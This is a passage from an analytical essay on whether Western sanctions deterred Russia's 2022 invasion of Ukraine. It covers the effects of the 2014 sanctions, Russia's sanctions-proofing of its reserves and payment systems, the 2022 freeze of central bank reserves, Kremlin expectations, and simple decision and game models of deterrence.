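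The 2019 estimate may be somewhat low. The Moscow Times' *Impact of Sanctions on Russia's GDP Less Severe Than Low Oil Prices* reported that the IMF attributed another 0.3 percentage points of lost growth a year to tight budgets and restrictive monetary policy. Russia was saving partly to protect itself against future sanctions, so some of that loss was an indirect effect of the sanctions.

Some estimates are much higher. The Atlantic Council's *The Impact of Western Sanctions on Russia* (2021) suggests that sanctions may have reduced growth by 2.5 to 3% a year, and notes that Russia grew by only 0.3% a year after 2014 while the world grew by 2.3%. But this implies that without sanctions Russia would have grown by about 3% a year, faster than the world average, despite the fall in the oil price. Analysts quoted in The Moscow Times' *Here's One Measure That Shows Sanctions on Russia Are Working*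 instead compared Russia's output with a forecast that would have looked reasonable in late 2013. They found a gap of 6%, but accepted that other shocks explained part of it.

The sanctioned firms suffered much more than the Russian economy as a whole. The economists Daniel Ahn and Rodney Ludema compared them with similar Russian firms that were not under sanctions, using data from 2012 to 2016. Relative to those firms, the sanctioned firms lost on average about a quarter of their revenue, over half the value of their assets and a third of their staff.

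The Congressional Research Service concluded that sanctions had a "negative but relatively modest" effect on Russia's growth. The economy shrank by 2% in 2015, but once oil prices recovered it grew by an average of 1.5% a year from 2016 to 2019, even though the West tightened some sanctions in those years. The effect was modest largely because Western governments had designed it to be. Moscow could therefore learn little from 2014 about how Russia would cope with sanctions meant to be devastating.

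### Did the threat of SWIFT removal stop a deeper advance?

According to Drezner, some former Obama administration officials claim that Russia would have widened the war in 2014–15 had the administration not threatened to cut its entire banking sector off from SWIFT. Others credit sanctions in general. The Atlantic Council paper argues that sanctions stopped an offensive that Putin had announced in the summer of 2014. Officials cited in *Will Biden's Sanctions Hold Him Back in Ukraine?* (Wong and Crowley 2022) say that sanctions kept Russian forces from going beyond Crimea and part of Donbas.

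Some circumstantial evidence supports these claims. In May 2014 Obama and Merkel threatened broad economic sanctions if Russia disrupted Ukraine's presidential election, and Russia generally let the vote go ahead outside the areas that separatists held. Russia also supported a ceasefire that September. In February 2015, after another escalation, its side held back from seizing the port city of Mariupol. Harrell thinks the threat of sanctions may have contributed on each occasion, though he calls the overall record mixed. Shagina likewise sees some evidence that tighter financial sanctions restrained Russia at Mariupol.

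The timing of events in 2014 does not always fit the claim that sanctions restrained Russia. The threat of sanctions did not stop Russia from sending hundreds of tanks and other weapons into Ukraine in July and August. Russia signed the first Minsk ceasefire protocol on 5 September, a week before that month's sanctions, so the threat of those sanctions could have influenced its decision to sign, but the sanctions themselves could not have.

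The evidence that the threat of removal from SWIFT worked is weaker still. Harrell credits "the threat of broader sanctions" over Mariupol and does not mention SWIFT. From 2014 onwards, American and European policymakers discussed removing Russia from the network, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they were reluctant because of the possible economic disruption. If the threat worked, Putin must have taken it more seriously than their reluctance warranted. Drezner thinks the claim is difficult to verify and that, even if it was true at the time, the deterrent effect did not last.

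Russia had other reasons to stop. Taking Mariupol would probably have meant fighting through a large city, with heavy losses and a bigger role for Russian troops whose presence Moscow denied. The Minsk agreements offered an easier way to influence Ukraine. The second agreement, which Germany and France brokered in February 2015, provided for constitutional reform in Ukraine. Moscow could therefore hope to use the territory its side already held to gain a lasting say in the country's politics.

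Russian arms sales to Iran raise a similar problem. They fell from $201 million a year to $18 million in 2007 as American sanctions and pressure increased. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) reports the argument that Russia was not deterred but weighed what it stood to gain and lose, and gave way to Washington when doing so served Russian interests. Deterrence works through the same calculation, so the argument shows only that sanctions were one consideration among several, which was probably true in Donbas as well.

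Even if the threat of sanctions did save Mariupol, sanctions that are enough to deter Russia from taking one city may not be enough to deter it from seeking control of Ukraine. Harrell describes a pattern in which Russia escalated to just short of where it expected new sanctions, or to where it expected to be able to manage them, and then eased off or opened talks. A government that behaves like this takes sanctions seriously, but it also learns how much it can do before they become severe.

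### Georgia, Skripal and Navalny

The response to Russia's five-day war with Georgia in August 2008 had given Moscow less reason to worry. Western governments imposed no economic sanctions. The EU postponed talks on a partnership agreement with Russia, but agreed that November to resume them. The following year the new Obama administration set out to "reset" relations.

In March 2018 a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury nearly killed Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence and expelled more than a hundred Russian diplomats within weeks, but the EU took ten months to impose sanctions on four intelligence officers. In August 2019, 17 months after the attack, the United States barred American investors from buying some new Russian government bonds directly, though they could still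 buy them from other investors.

The EU moved faster after the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020, imposing sanctions in two months, but they covered only six senior officials and a research institute. In May 2021, the Biden administration waived sanctions on the company behind Nord Stream 2, partly to repair relations with Germany.

The United States had tried one much harsher measure in April 2018, when it imposed blocking sanctions on Rusal, one of the world's largest aluminium producers. The sanctions unsettled global markets and raised the price of alumina, the raw material for aluminium, and European officials warned of factory closures. Washington gave companies more time to end their dealings with Rusal and lifted the sanctions in January 2019, after the billionaire Oleg Deripaska agreed to give up control of the company. Moscow had seen that sanctions on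 a major Russian exporter also caused serious trouble for Western governments.

### Two possible lessons

One lesson Moscow could have drawn is that the West would not accept the economic costs of severe sanctions. Western governments had spared oil and gas, and had softened their approach to Rusal when the costs reached Europe. Shagina writes that Moscow saw the piecemeal measures as a sign of weak resolve and a chance to exploit divisions among Western countries. On this reading, Moscow would have taken the 2021 threats largely as a bluff.

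Russia could also have learned that it would face sanctions but could survive them. The EU's measures expired every six months or every year unless all its members agreed to renew them, and for almost eight years they did. Meanwhile, the Russian state supported the affected firms with contracts and capital, and the economy grew by 4.7% in 2021. In a remark quoted by Wadhams, Putin told a Russian news agency in 2020, "To hell with those sanctions," and added that they had made Russians use their brains.

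In the decision rule, the first lesson lowers q, the chance Moscow assigned to sanctions following an attack, and the second lowers S, the cost it expected from them. A firmer public commitment to severe sanctions could have corrected Moscow's belief about their likelihood, but not its belief about their cost.

The two lessons are compatible if Moscow thought that mild sanctions were almost certain and severe ones unlikely. The doubtful leader in the earlier example attacks unless the added cost exceeds 30. If he is sure that an attack will bring new sanctions, and thinks there is an 80% chance that they will cost him 15 and a 20% chance that they will cost him 60, his expected cost is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 24, so he attacks. He would hold back only if he put the chance of severe sanctions above one in three. Together, the two lessons fit the record from 2014 to 2021 better than either does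 alone, and they match Harrell's account, in which Russia escalated as far as it thought it could manage.

The forecasts that Russian officials gave Putin before the invasion would be the best evidence for telling the two lessons apart. If they left out a freeze of the central bank's reserves because officials thought the West would never impose one, that would support the first lesson. If they included a freeze and Putin judged the damage bearable, that would support the second. His public defiance is little help, since he had reason to sound unworried in either case. Russian officials later admitted that the scale of the 2022 sanctions surprised them, which points towards the first lesson, at least for the harshest measures, but does not show what Putin himself had expected.

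Russia's preparations also offer evidence of what it expected. A government that thinks every threat is a bluff has little reason to spend money protecting itself, so heavy spending would suggest that Russia expected some sanctions. What it left unprotected may show which measures it thought the West would never take.

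## How did Russia prepare its economy for sanctions?

Russia began to protect its economy soon after the first sanctions of 2014. Making changes in advance so that sanctions hurt less is called sanctions-proofing, and Russia's version is often called "Fortress Russia". Most of Russia's changes responded to sanctions that Western governments had already imposed or discussed.

The reserve shares in the table below all come from one series, published by Russia's central bank, the Bank of Russia (2022), because published figures differ. For example, the Japan Times put the dollar share for 2021 at 16%, while the bank put it at 10.9% at the end of that year. Both may be right, because the share roughly halved during 2021. The total for 2015 comes from *Banks are stopping Putin from tapping a $630 billion war chest* (Gordon, 2022), and the export figures come from *Western Financial Warfare and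 Russia's De-dollarization Strategy* (Shagina, 2022).

| Preparation | Sanction it guarded against | Starting point | Last figure before the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger reserves | Loss of foreign loans, and a run on the rouble | $368 billion (2015) | $630.6 billion (end of 2021) |
| Fewer dollars in the reserves | An American freeze | 41.6% (end of 2013) | 10.9% (end of 2021) |
| More yuan in the reserves | A Western freeze | 0% (end of 2013) | 17.1% (end of 2021) |
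| More gold in the reserves | A freeze by any foreign government | 8.3% (end of 2013) | 21.5% (end of 2021) |
| Fewer exports priced in dollars | Loss of access to dollar payments | 79.6% (2013) | 55.7% (2020) |
| Mir payment cards | Withdrawal of Visa and Mastercard | None | 113.6 million cards (end of 2021) |
| SPFS messaging system | Removal from SWIFT | None | 331 users (end of 2021) |

### Reserves, savings and debt

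The central bank can support the rouble by using dollars or euros from its reserves to buy roubles. After Russia annexed Crimea, the rouble lost half its value against the dollar and the bank spent $130 billion defending it, by Gordon's account. Much of the later growth in the reserves therefore replaced money the bank had already spent. By the end of 2021, the reserves were the fifth largest in the world, according to BOFIT's *Russia's foreign currency and gold reserves hit record high* (2022).

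From 2017, most of the new money came from oil under Russia's fiscal rule. Whenever the oil price exceeded a fairly low reference price, the government converted the extra tax revenue into foreign currency and put it into the National Wealth Fund, a state savings fund. BOFIT (2022) put the fund's liquid assets, which the government could spend quickly, at about $115 billion on 1 April 2022, or 7.5% of the previous year's GDP. That sum is already counted in the central bank's reserves. The government could use it to keep paying salaries and pensions for a time if sanctions cut its oil revenue or its access to loans.

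Russia also reduced its foreign debt, partly because the credit limits of 2014 forced many firms to pay off old loans. This meant a further ban on lending would do less damage. The government owed little. In 2021, the United States barred American investors from buying new Russian government bonds directly from the state, but foreigners' holdings of those bonds still rose to a record 3.4 trillion roubles in the third quarter.

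### Payments

The United States can block payments in dollars because they pass through American banks. Shagina dates Russia's official strategy of moving away from the dollar to a 2017 American sanctions law, and says the 2018 sanctions on Oleg Deripaska's companies gave it a further push. After those sanctions, Russia sold $101 billion of US government debt. In June 2021 the finance ministry announced that the National Wealth Fund would cut its dollar holdings from 35% of its assets to zero.

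Exporters moved away from the dollar more slowly, and mostly to euros. The dollar's share of Russian export payments fell by 24 percentage points between 2013 and 2020, while the euro's rose by 18 points and the rouble's by fewer than five. The switch to euros reduced Russian companies' exposure to US sanctions but increased their exposure to EU sanctions.

Russia's Mir payment cards and SPFS, its alternative to the SWIFT bank messaging system, both date from 2014. Mir runs on a domestic network, so no foreign company can switch it off. The state made Mir cards compulsory for people who receive welfare and other payments from the budget, and by the end of 2021 about a third of Russian cards were Mir cards. The same network also processed Visa and Mastercard payments inside Russia, so those cards kept working there after the two companies left in March 2022. Mir was much weaker abroad, where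 fourteen countries accepted its cards at the end of 2021 but only ten did by April 2022.

SPFS, Russia's alternative to SWIFT, carries payment instructions between banks. Both banks must belong to the network, and nearly all its members were Russian. The number of foreign users doubled in 2021, but only to 39. If SWIFT cut off Russian banks, SPFS could therefore keep payments moving within Russia but do little for foreign trade.

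### Food, factories and new partners

In August 2014, Russia retaliated against Western sanctions by banning food imports from the West. The ban also protected Russian farmers from competition and made the country less dependent on imported food, which becomes expensive when the rouble falls. The government tried to reduce industry's dependence on imports too, using oil and gas revenue to help manufacturers replace foreign parts with Russian ones.

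Russia also looked for trading partners that were unlikely to join Western sanctions. In 2014 it signed an agreement with China that let their central banks swap up to $24.5 billion of their currencies, and it renewed the agreement in 2017. In 2019 Putin hosted a summit with African leaders, but Africa took only about 3.8% of Russian exports the following year. China bought far more, but its trade with Russia still depended on Western currency. Shagina reports that Chinese customers paid in euros for more than 83% of Russia's exports to China in 2020.

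### Was this preparation for war?

Russia had good reasons to save that were unrelated to war. It depends on oil, whose price can collapse, and it had gone through financial crises in 2008, 2014 and 2020. The fiscal rule bought foreign currency more or less automatically when oil was expensive. The Bank of Russia attributes the record level of reserves at the end of 2021 mainly to those purchases and to an allocation from the International Monetary Fund. Some of the timing also fits badly with a plan for war in early 2022. The original programme for moving away from the dollar, drawn up by the head of the state bank VTB, had a target date of 2024. In late January 2022, a month before the invasion, the central bank suspended its purchases of foreign currency to calm the market.

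Some of Russia's preparation went beyond ordinary prudence. The Bank of Russia's *Annual Report for 2022* says that the bank expected political tensions to get worse and decided in 2014 to speed up its purchases of assets that unfriendly states could not freeze, such as gold, yuan and foreign banknotes, although these are harder to sell quickly. A central bank worried only about oil prices would have had no reason to accept that disadvantage. Russia had also saved more than its own target. TASS's *Russia's international reserves up 2.59% in December 2022* (2023) gives the central bank's target as $500 billion, some $130 billion less than it held on the eve of the invasion.

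There is strong evidence that Russia prepared for sanctions, but only weak evidence that it did so with this particular war in mind. A government may guard against sanctions because it intends to keep doing things that provoke them. Russia's central bank also increased its euro holdings in the year before the full-scale invasion, which it probably would not have done if it had known the invasion was coming. This is weaker evidence about Putin's own plans, since he could have been planning a war without telling the people who managed the reserves.

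### What stayed within reach

According to Bloomberg News' *Russia Added Yuan, Euro to Reserves Before War, Cut Dollar Share*, the dollar's share of Russia's reserves fell from 21.2% to 10.9% during 2021, while the euro's rose from 29.2% to 33.9%. The euro's gain offset almost half of the dollar's decline. The pound made up 6.2% of the reserves, the yen 5.9%, and the Canadian and Australian dollars 4.2% combined.

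About 61% of Russia's reserves were still in the currencies of the United States and its allies. Because total reserves had grown so much, this came to roughly $380 billion, slightly more than Russia's entire reserves in 2015. More than a quarter of the reserves were in Germany and France. The strategy offered good protection against sanctions by the United States alone, but very little if Europe and Japan joined in.

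The central bank maintains that it had to hold dollars and euros because Russian companies and households had debts, contracts and savings in those currencies and would need them, not yuan, in a crisis. After its experience in 2008 and 2014, the bank thought it needed up to several hundred billion dollars' worth.

Moving its dollars and euros to a friendlier country would not have helped Russia much. A dollar deposit in a third country still corresponds to a balance at an American bank, and a euro deposit to one at a European bank, so American and European authorities can usually find the owner and block the money. Banknotes are the only exception, but a country can ship in and store only a limited number.

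Russia's central bank had just lost the use of half its reserves when it argued that it had needed to hold euros, and this defence is only partly convincing. The need for euros explains why the bank kept a large stock of them, but not why it bought more in 2021, unless it thought Europe was much less likely than the United States to freeze its reserves.

### The freeze

When the invasion began on 24 February 2022, Russians hurried to change their roubles into dollars and euros, and the central bank started selling reserves to support the currency. Two days later, on Saturday 26 February, the European Commission, France, Germany, Italy, Britain, Canada and the United States announced that they would stop the central bank from using its reserves. By Monday the ban was in force and Japan had joined.

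The governments forbade anyone under their jurisdiction to deal with the Bank of Russia or its assets. The bank could no longer sell its bonds or spend its deposits, though Russia remains the legal owner of both. Moiseienko (2023), in *Legal*, finds it debatable whether international law on state immunity protects a central bank from such an order, but virtually certain that this freeze is lawful as a countermeasure to Russia's invasion.

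The freeze covered about half the reserves. The finance minister, Anton Siluanov, put the amount at $300 billion out of $640 billion, according to the Interfax report *CBR has taken no gold out of Russia*. Moiseienko gives about $350 billion, a figure from the governments that imposed the freeze, and notes that nobody has published an exact breakdown by country. Both amounts are smaller than the total reserves in Western currencies, at least partly because the central bank kept some of its foreign currency as banknotes in its own vaults.

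The United States had previously frozen the reserves of Iran, Syria, Venezuela and Afghanistan, but no government had done this to an economy of Russia's size. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, later said that none of the country's forecasters had imagined that its reserves would be frozen. The economist Adam Tooze, whom Gordon quotes, thought Moscow's reliance on its reserves had made "perfect sense" because they had been a source of stability during its earlier attack on Ukraine.

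Russia could still use its gold, yuan and foreign banknotes. The gold, worth $133 billion at the end of 2021, was in Russia. The yuan were in China, mostly in government bonds. The central bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina, told parliament in spring 2022 that these holdings were sufficient.

Yuan and gold were much less convenient than the assets Russia had lost. The Atlantic Council points out that Beijing could stop Russia from selling its Chinese bonds by restricting the flow of yuan out of China. Gold is difficult to sell in large quantities when the main Western markets refuse it, and the G7 banned imports of Russian gold in June 2022. Even so, gold has remained a store of wealth that the West cannot reach. The Bank of Russia's *International Reserves of the Russian Federation* (2026) values the country's gold at $299 billion at the end of June 2026.

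The central bank could not sell its blocked dollars and euros to support the rouble, which fell from 87 per dollar on 24 February to 102 a week later. The bank raised its main interest rate from 9.5% to 20%, stopped foreigners from selling Russian securities, limited transfers abroad and suspended trading in shares. It also lent ten trillion roubles to commercial banks.

Russia's most useful emergency measure was probably an order that exporters sell 80% of their foreign-currency earnings, which brought in dollars and euros that the central bank could no longer supply. The order worked because the coalition had exempted energy payments from sanctions, so exporters kept earning foreign currency. Moiseienko found no evidence of a sustained and significant fall in the rouble. Russia's preparations had failed at their most important point, and it got through the first months largely thanks to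 oil and gas sales that the West had chosen not to stop.

### Imported technology

A central bank can exchange dollars for gold or yuan fairly quickly, but replacing foreign machinery and electronics takes many years. *Lessons in Sanctions-Proofing from Russia* (Glenn 2023, The Washington Quarterly) describes Russia's import substitution programme as incomplete when the wartime sanctions began in 2022, and reports that important manufacturers were left searching for parts.

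A country can use its reserves to pay for imports when its income falls, but not to buy microchips that export controls forbid the maker to sell. Russia had to find other suppliers. After the invasion, it turned to Iran and North Korea for military technology, and some Chinese firms reportedly sold technology to Russian defence companies. This reduced the damage, but it owed little to Russia's preparations before the invasion.

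### What sanctions-proofing can and cannot do

Glenn, a political scientist at MIT, argues that sanctions-proofing can help a government continue its policies under sanctions but cannot make it immune to them. Support for sanctioned firms reduces the harm and keeps them loyal. Bringing rich citizens' money home also reduces the harm, and it gives those citizens more reason to want the Kremlin's policies to succeed. Russia encouraged this in 2018 with a tax-free zone on an island near Vladivostok. New trading partners provide other markets and suppliers.

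Glenn finds that the 2022 sanctions overcame much of Russia's preparations, partly because so many countries acted together and so quickly. Swapping dollars for euros and yen does not protect reserves from a coalition that issues all three currencies, and the freeze came too quickly for Russia to buy more yuan.

Many companies in countries that had imposed no sanctions also cut back their business with Russia, because they depended on the dollar and feared American penalties or losing access to it. Chinese phone makers reduced their shipments to Russia by more than half, and UnionPay, China's state-owned card network, refused to work with sanctioned Russian banks. Russia had been counting on UnionPay to replace Visa and Mastercard.

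But Glenn also warns against expecting too much from sanctions that get past a country's defences. Governments adapt, and Russia could still pay for the war as long as it could sell oil and gas. Much of the evidence for Glenn's argument comes from the first year of the war. It therefore concerns how well the preparations worked once sanctions arrived, while deterrence depends on how well Putin thought they would work before he invaded.

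In the decision rule, a leader's preparations reduce S, the cost he expects from sanctions, by as much as he believes they do. Suppose the doubtful leader from the earlier example, who attacks unless the added cost is above 30, is sure that sanctions will come if he attacks and only then. Without preparations, they would cost him 60. His preparations reduce that to 45, which would still deter him if he knew it, but he believes his advisers, who tell him it is 25. He attacks, and the sanctions cost him more than he was willing to accept. If he had distrusted the preparations and still expected a cost of 60, he would not have attacked.

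Flawed defenses against sanctions can weaken the threat of sanctions as much as sound ones, provided that the leader doesn't know about the flaw. In February 2022, a leader who looked only at the size of Russia's reserves, or only at the falling share held in dollars, could easily have overestimated Russia's protection. Just after the invasion began, The Japan Times reported that Russia's retreat from the dollar would help insulate it from some of the worst effects of sanctions. But days before the invasion, analysts at the Atlantic Council had publicly warned that moving away from the dollar would not make Russia's economy sanctions-proof.

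Russia's savings were also limited. The National Wealth Fund shrank from about 7% of GDP before the war to 1.7% by April 2026, according to finance ministry figures reported in Euromaidan Press' *Russia's top bankers break taboo, admit war is hurting the economy* (2026).

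## What did the Kremlin expect the West to do?

About a month before the invasion, Herman Gref briefed Putin on what Western sanctions could do to Russia. Gref ran Sberbank, the country's largest bank, and was a former economy minister. According to a Financial Times account of the briefing, relayed in part by The Kyiv Independent's *Putin's liberal team*, Gref and Putin's other confidants were "too timid" to tell him directly not to start a war. After the invasion began, Gref was "in a state of total shock".

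If this account is right, Putin had heard about the cost of sanctions from people who understood it but would not state the obvious conclusion in front of him. Gref's shock also suggests that he had not expected Putin to invade.

### What officials expected

In public, Russia's finance ministry officials were calm. On 14 January 2022 Anton Siluanov, the finance minister, blamed the rouble's swings on investors who became nervous whenever they heard of new sanctions, and said the swings were "rather short-term" (TASS's *Ruble volatility is short-term, depends on geopolitics*). *Russian bonds would weather sanctions, but yields would rise* (Korsunskaya, 2022) reports that his deputy, Timur Maksimov, expected tighter sanctions on government bonds to make borrowing more expensive and unsettle the market for a while. Maksimov thought Russia had enough domestic investors to cope, and he left the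 ministry's borrowing plans for the year unchanged.

On 16 February, eight days before the invasion, Siluanov said that harsh sanctions would be unpleasant but not fatal. Interfax's *Siluanov* (2022) adds that he thought the West had set aside for the time being the idea of cutting Russia off from SWIFT. He had good reason to think so, because Reuters reported at the time that, according to American and European officials, their planned package did not include a SWIFT ban.

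A finance minister who predicts disaster can start a run on the banks, so these statements are weak evidence of what Siluanov believed in private. His promise that the state would secure all bank deposits and transactions, including those in foreign currency, is more revealing. To keep it in a crisis, the state would need dollars and euros, which normally meant using the reserves. After the invasion the central bank lost access to about half of the reserves and suspended cash withdrawals from people's foreign-currency accounts (Lyutova 2022, *The banker's dilemma*). Siluanov either did not expect a reserve freeze or made a promise he knew he might have to break.

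Before the invasion, Russian central bank officials modelled scenarios that included removal from SWIFT, but they thought sanctions on the bank's own reserves were too extreme to be more than hypothetical, according to a March 2022 Bloomberg report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Russia central banker wanted out over Ukraine, but Putin said no* (2022). They left out a reserve freeze because they thought the West would not impose one, not because they thought Russia could bear it, though Moscow could have drawn either lesson from 2014.

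The report relies on unnamed sources, and eight current and former employees of the bank told Lyutova and her co-author that they did not believe its main claim, that the bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina, tried to resign. Their doubts do not concern the report's account of the scenarios, which the bank's investments support. The bank raised the euro's share of its reserves in 2021, which it would hardly have done if it had seriously expected Europe to freeze them.

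The forecasters may also have assessed the wrong scenario, because they may not have known that an invasion was planned. A government official told The Moscow Times (2022) that only the security forces knew about the operation beforehand, not Nabiullina or the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin. After the invasion, Russian officials joked that the war had surprised Putin twice, with an army so useless that it could not win despite long preparation and technocrats so clever that they saved the economy with no warning (Bloomberg, *How Russia’s central bank chief kept its wartime economy alive*, 2024).

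If nobody told the central bank about the plan, it was probably forecasting how the West would respond to troops on the border or to a limited attack in Donbas. A reserve freeze was unlikely in either case. Estimating the response to an assault on Kyiv required knowledge of both the military plan and the financial risks, and it is not clear that anyone but Putin could weigh both.

This secrecy may not have been complete. The Moscow Times also quotes a retired secret service general who said the best-informed officials opposed the operation. He counted Mishustin among them, which does not fit the claim that Mishustin knew nothing. Another was Sergei Naryshkin, the head of the foreign intelligence service, whom Putin humiliated on television at a Security Council meeting on 21 February. SWP infers from his agency's reputation and his hesitation at the meeting that the agency had very likely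 produced a more realistic assessment of Ukraine's army and the effect of sanctions. If so, Putin had access to a better forecast and disregarded it.

### Lavrov's admission

On 23 March 2022 Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, told students in Moscow that nobody predicting Western sanctions "could have pictured" the reserve freeze, according to the Washington Examiner's *Russian senior official admits Western sanctions caught country off guard*. He called the freeze "just thievery". The newspaper described his comments as the first time a Russian official had admitted to being unprepared.

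Lavrov had little to gain from admitting that his government had left $300 billion where its opponents could freeze it, which is a reason to believe him. But his remark is also an excuse, because officials in Moscow are not to blame for failing to prevent the freeze if nobody could have foreseen it. Lavrov was already calling the freeze lawless, which made the failure to plan for it seem more reasonable. On 2 March he had told Al Jazeera that it was "nothing but theft" and that the West had thrown out its own rules (Interfax's *Lavrov describes West's freeze on Russian Central Bank's assets as theft* (2022)).

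Still, the surprise was probably genuine. The central bank chose its mix of currencies before anyone needed an excuse, and that choice supports what Lavrov said.

A leader who had expected modest damage would have been wrong about which sanctions were coming, but not far wrong about their effect on Russia's output in 2022. In March economists predicted that output would fall by more than 10% that year. It fell by barely more than 1%, by Bloomberg's figure, as emergency measures calmed the banks, energy earnings poured in and arms factories increased production. The freeze on central bank reserves was harsher than Moscow expected, but the sanctions on oil and gas were mild for most of the year.

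### Why severe sanctions looked unlikely

Europe's need for Russian energy gave Putin his best reason to doubt the threats. Tatsiana Kulakevich writes in *The War in Ukraine* that in 2021 Russia supplied as much as 40% of the EU's natural gas, 27% of its imported oil and 46% of its imported coal. Russia had supplied about a third of Europe's gas at the time of the first sanctions, so the dependence had not shrunk. Germany, whose consent the EU needed for any sanctions, was the largest buyer of Russian gas and took 19% of Russia's exports.

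Russia depended on Europe too. Mineral fuels made up 43% of its exports, and about half of them went to Europe. Europe supplied 43% of Russia's imports, including machinery, medicines and much of its advanced technology. A complete break would have hurt both sides. But in 2014, and again over the aluminium producer Rusal, Western governments had designed or softened their sanctions to limit the harm to themselves.

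Besides oil and gas, the West depended on Russia for nuclear fuel. Russia had 46% of the world's capacity to enrich uranium for power stations. Five EU countries ran Soviet-built reactors that relied entirely on Russian fuel, and the United States bought Russian uranium and did not ban imports of it until 2024.

On energy, Putin's expectations were largely right. The EU did not agree on a partial oil embargo until June 2022, and its ban on crude oil arriving by sea took effect that December. Kulakevich writes that Putin knew the most powerful sanctions would also be expensive for the West. An oil embargo would raise prices at European filling stations, but freezing the Russian central bank's reserves was much less expensive for Europe because it did not cut off anything households or factories needed to buy. Moscow seems to have assumed that any measure severe enough to shock Russia would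 be too painful for Europe to impose, and the freeze was an exception.

Kulakevich also thinks that two decades of weak responses had given Putin a sense of impunity. Besides Georgia and Crimea, she points to Chechnya, where Russian forces destroyed the city of Grozny in 1999 and 2000. The American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, criticised Russia's conduct but said there was no point in considering economic sanctions. This record makes Putin's confidence understandable, but it does not prove that he based his confidence on it.

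Diplomacy may have strengthened that impression. French and German leaders saw their talks with Putin as a way to keep communication open. SWP argues that Russian leaders saw the talks as a sign of weakness, because they believe that governments ask to talk only when they lack the leverage to impose their will. On this view, the separate French and German approaches and Germany's long defence of Nord Stream 2 against American objections suggested that both countries might undercut Washington. Biden similarly said on 22 February that Putin had not been counting on the allies to work in unison.

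SWP bases its argument on Russian policy debates and Putin's behaviour, not on any record of his deliberations, and one of its own examples raises a difficulty for that argument. At the meeting on 21 February, Putin sounded irritated and disappointed about his talks with Macron, apparently because he had hoped for concessions and received none. By then he had some evidence that the Europeans would not break with Washington, yet he attacked three days later.

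### An expected victory within days

The Kremlin also expected a very short war. Kulakevich cites interviews in which captured Russian soldiers said they had food and fuel for only two or three days, and reports that the Ukrainian army found parade uniforms in a suburb of Kyiv. SWP's evidence is stronger, because prisoners may say what their captors want to hear. The invasion force included conscripts and police units, which suggests that its planners expected to control towns soon after crossing the border. In the first days of the war, Putin appealed to the Ukrainian army to seize power and make peace, and SWP thinks he believed that it might.

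Putin could have found reasons to doubt that Ukraine was weak. In a telephone poll in the first half of February, 57.5% of Ukrainians said they were ready to join armed or civil resistance to an invasion. But American officials also underestimated Ukraine's strength. Three weeks before the attack, the press was reporting that they expected Ukraine to fall within 72 hours.

SWP suggests that Moscow had the 2008 war with Georgia in mind. Russia had threatened the Georgian capital, and French President Nicolas Sarkozy then mediated and helped press Russia's terms on the Georgian government. A similar advance on Kyiv could end in a settlement before the West had agreed on severe measures. According to SWP, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Putin's Security Council, acknowledged that Russia expected only a temporary increase in sanctions.

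In the decision rule, the chance of winning (p) and the expected cost of sanctions are independent, but they are linked for a leader who expects severe sanctions only if the war drags on.

In the earlier examples, where victory is worth 100, the war costs 20 and waiting costs 10, a leader who is certain that an attack will bring sanctions costing 60 attacks only if he puts his chance of winning above 0.7. Now suppose he expects the sanctions to cost him only 15 if he wins quickly, and 60 if the attack stalls and fails. The expected cost of sanctions is then 15p + 60(1 − p), and he attacks if

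100p − 20 − [15p + 60(1 − p)] > −10,

which is true whenever p is above about 0.48. He is now willing to attack even if he thinks failure slightly more likely than success. Overrating his army does double damage to the threat, since it makes victory look likelier and the sanctions look smaller.

### Kulakevich's game

Kulakevich uses a game to explain why an attacker might expect a mild response. The players are an attacker (Russia), a target (Ukraine) and a third-party defender (the West). She assumes the target always fights back, so only the attacker and the defender make choices.

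1. The attacker decides whether to attack. If it does not, the status quo continues.
2. If it attacks, the defender decides whether to send its own forces. If it does, the war is multilateral. If it does not, the war stays bilateral, even if the defender imposes sanctions.
3. In a bilateral war, the defender chooses between minimal involvement and stronger support for the target. Kulakevich associates minimal involvement with a short war and stronger support with a long one.

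The payoffs depend on the following quantities:

- x is the size of the change that the attacker is trying to impose, such as control of one region or of a whole country. Whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses.
- pbS and pbL are the attacker's chances of winning a short and a long bilateral war.
- AbS and AbL are the attacker's costs in a short and a long bilateral war.
- DbS and DbL are the defender's costs in the same two wars.
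- pm, Am and Dm are the attacker's chance of winning, the attacker's cost and the defender's cost in a multilateral war.

| Outcome | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 0 |
| Short bilateral war | pbS·x − AbS | −pbS·x − DbS |
| Long bilateral war | pbL·x − AbL | −pbL·x − DbL |
| Multilateral war | pm·x − Am | −pm·x − Dm |

A multilateral war costs both players more, and the attacker is less likely to win it. NATO had publicly ruled out fighting for Ukraine, so the defender's real choice was how much to do in a bilateral war. It hardens its response if the long war is better for it than the short one:

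−pbL·x − DbL > −pbS·x − DbS

Collecting the terms in x gives (pbS − pbL)x > DbL − DbS. If the attacker is more likely to win the short war than the long one, dividing by pbS − pbL gives

**x > (DbL − DbS) / (pbS − pbL)**

The defender supports the target strongly if the attacker is trying to take more than a certain threshold. That threshold is the extra cost to the defender of strong support, divided by how much that support reduces the attacker's chance of winning.

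An example with invented numbers shows how trade affects the defender's choice. Suppose minimal support would cost the defender 5 and strong support 25, and strong support would cut the attacker's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.5. The threshold for x is then 20/0.4 = 50, so the defender gives strong support if the attacker wants the whole country (x = 100), but not if it wants one region (x = 30). If the defender relies on the attacker's gas, strong support might cost it 65. That raises the threshold to 60/0.4 = 150, and the attacker can try to take the whole country and still face only a minimal response.

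The defender also stays passive if it thinks its help would make little difference. If strong support costs 25 but would cut the attacker's chance of success only from 0.9 to 0.8, the threshold is 20/0.1 = 200. Western governments were in roughly this position in early February 2022, when they depended on Russian gas and many officials thought Kyiv would fall within days. They still depended on the gas in March, but Ukraine's resistance had shown that outside help could make a difference.

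The game captures this reasoning well, but it does not explain the invasion. Kulakevich assumes complete information, which means that each player knows the other's payoffs. The attacker therefore knows in advance whether the defender will harden, and it attacks only if the war that follows is still worth fighting. Yet Kulakevich explains the invasion by saying that "The Kremlin miscalculated." To model a miscalculation, she would have to let the attacker hold mistaken beliefs about the payoffs.

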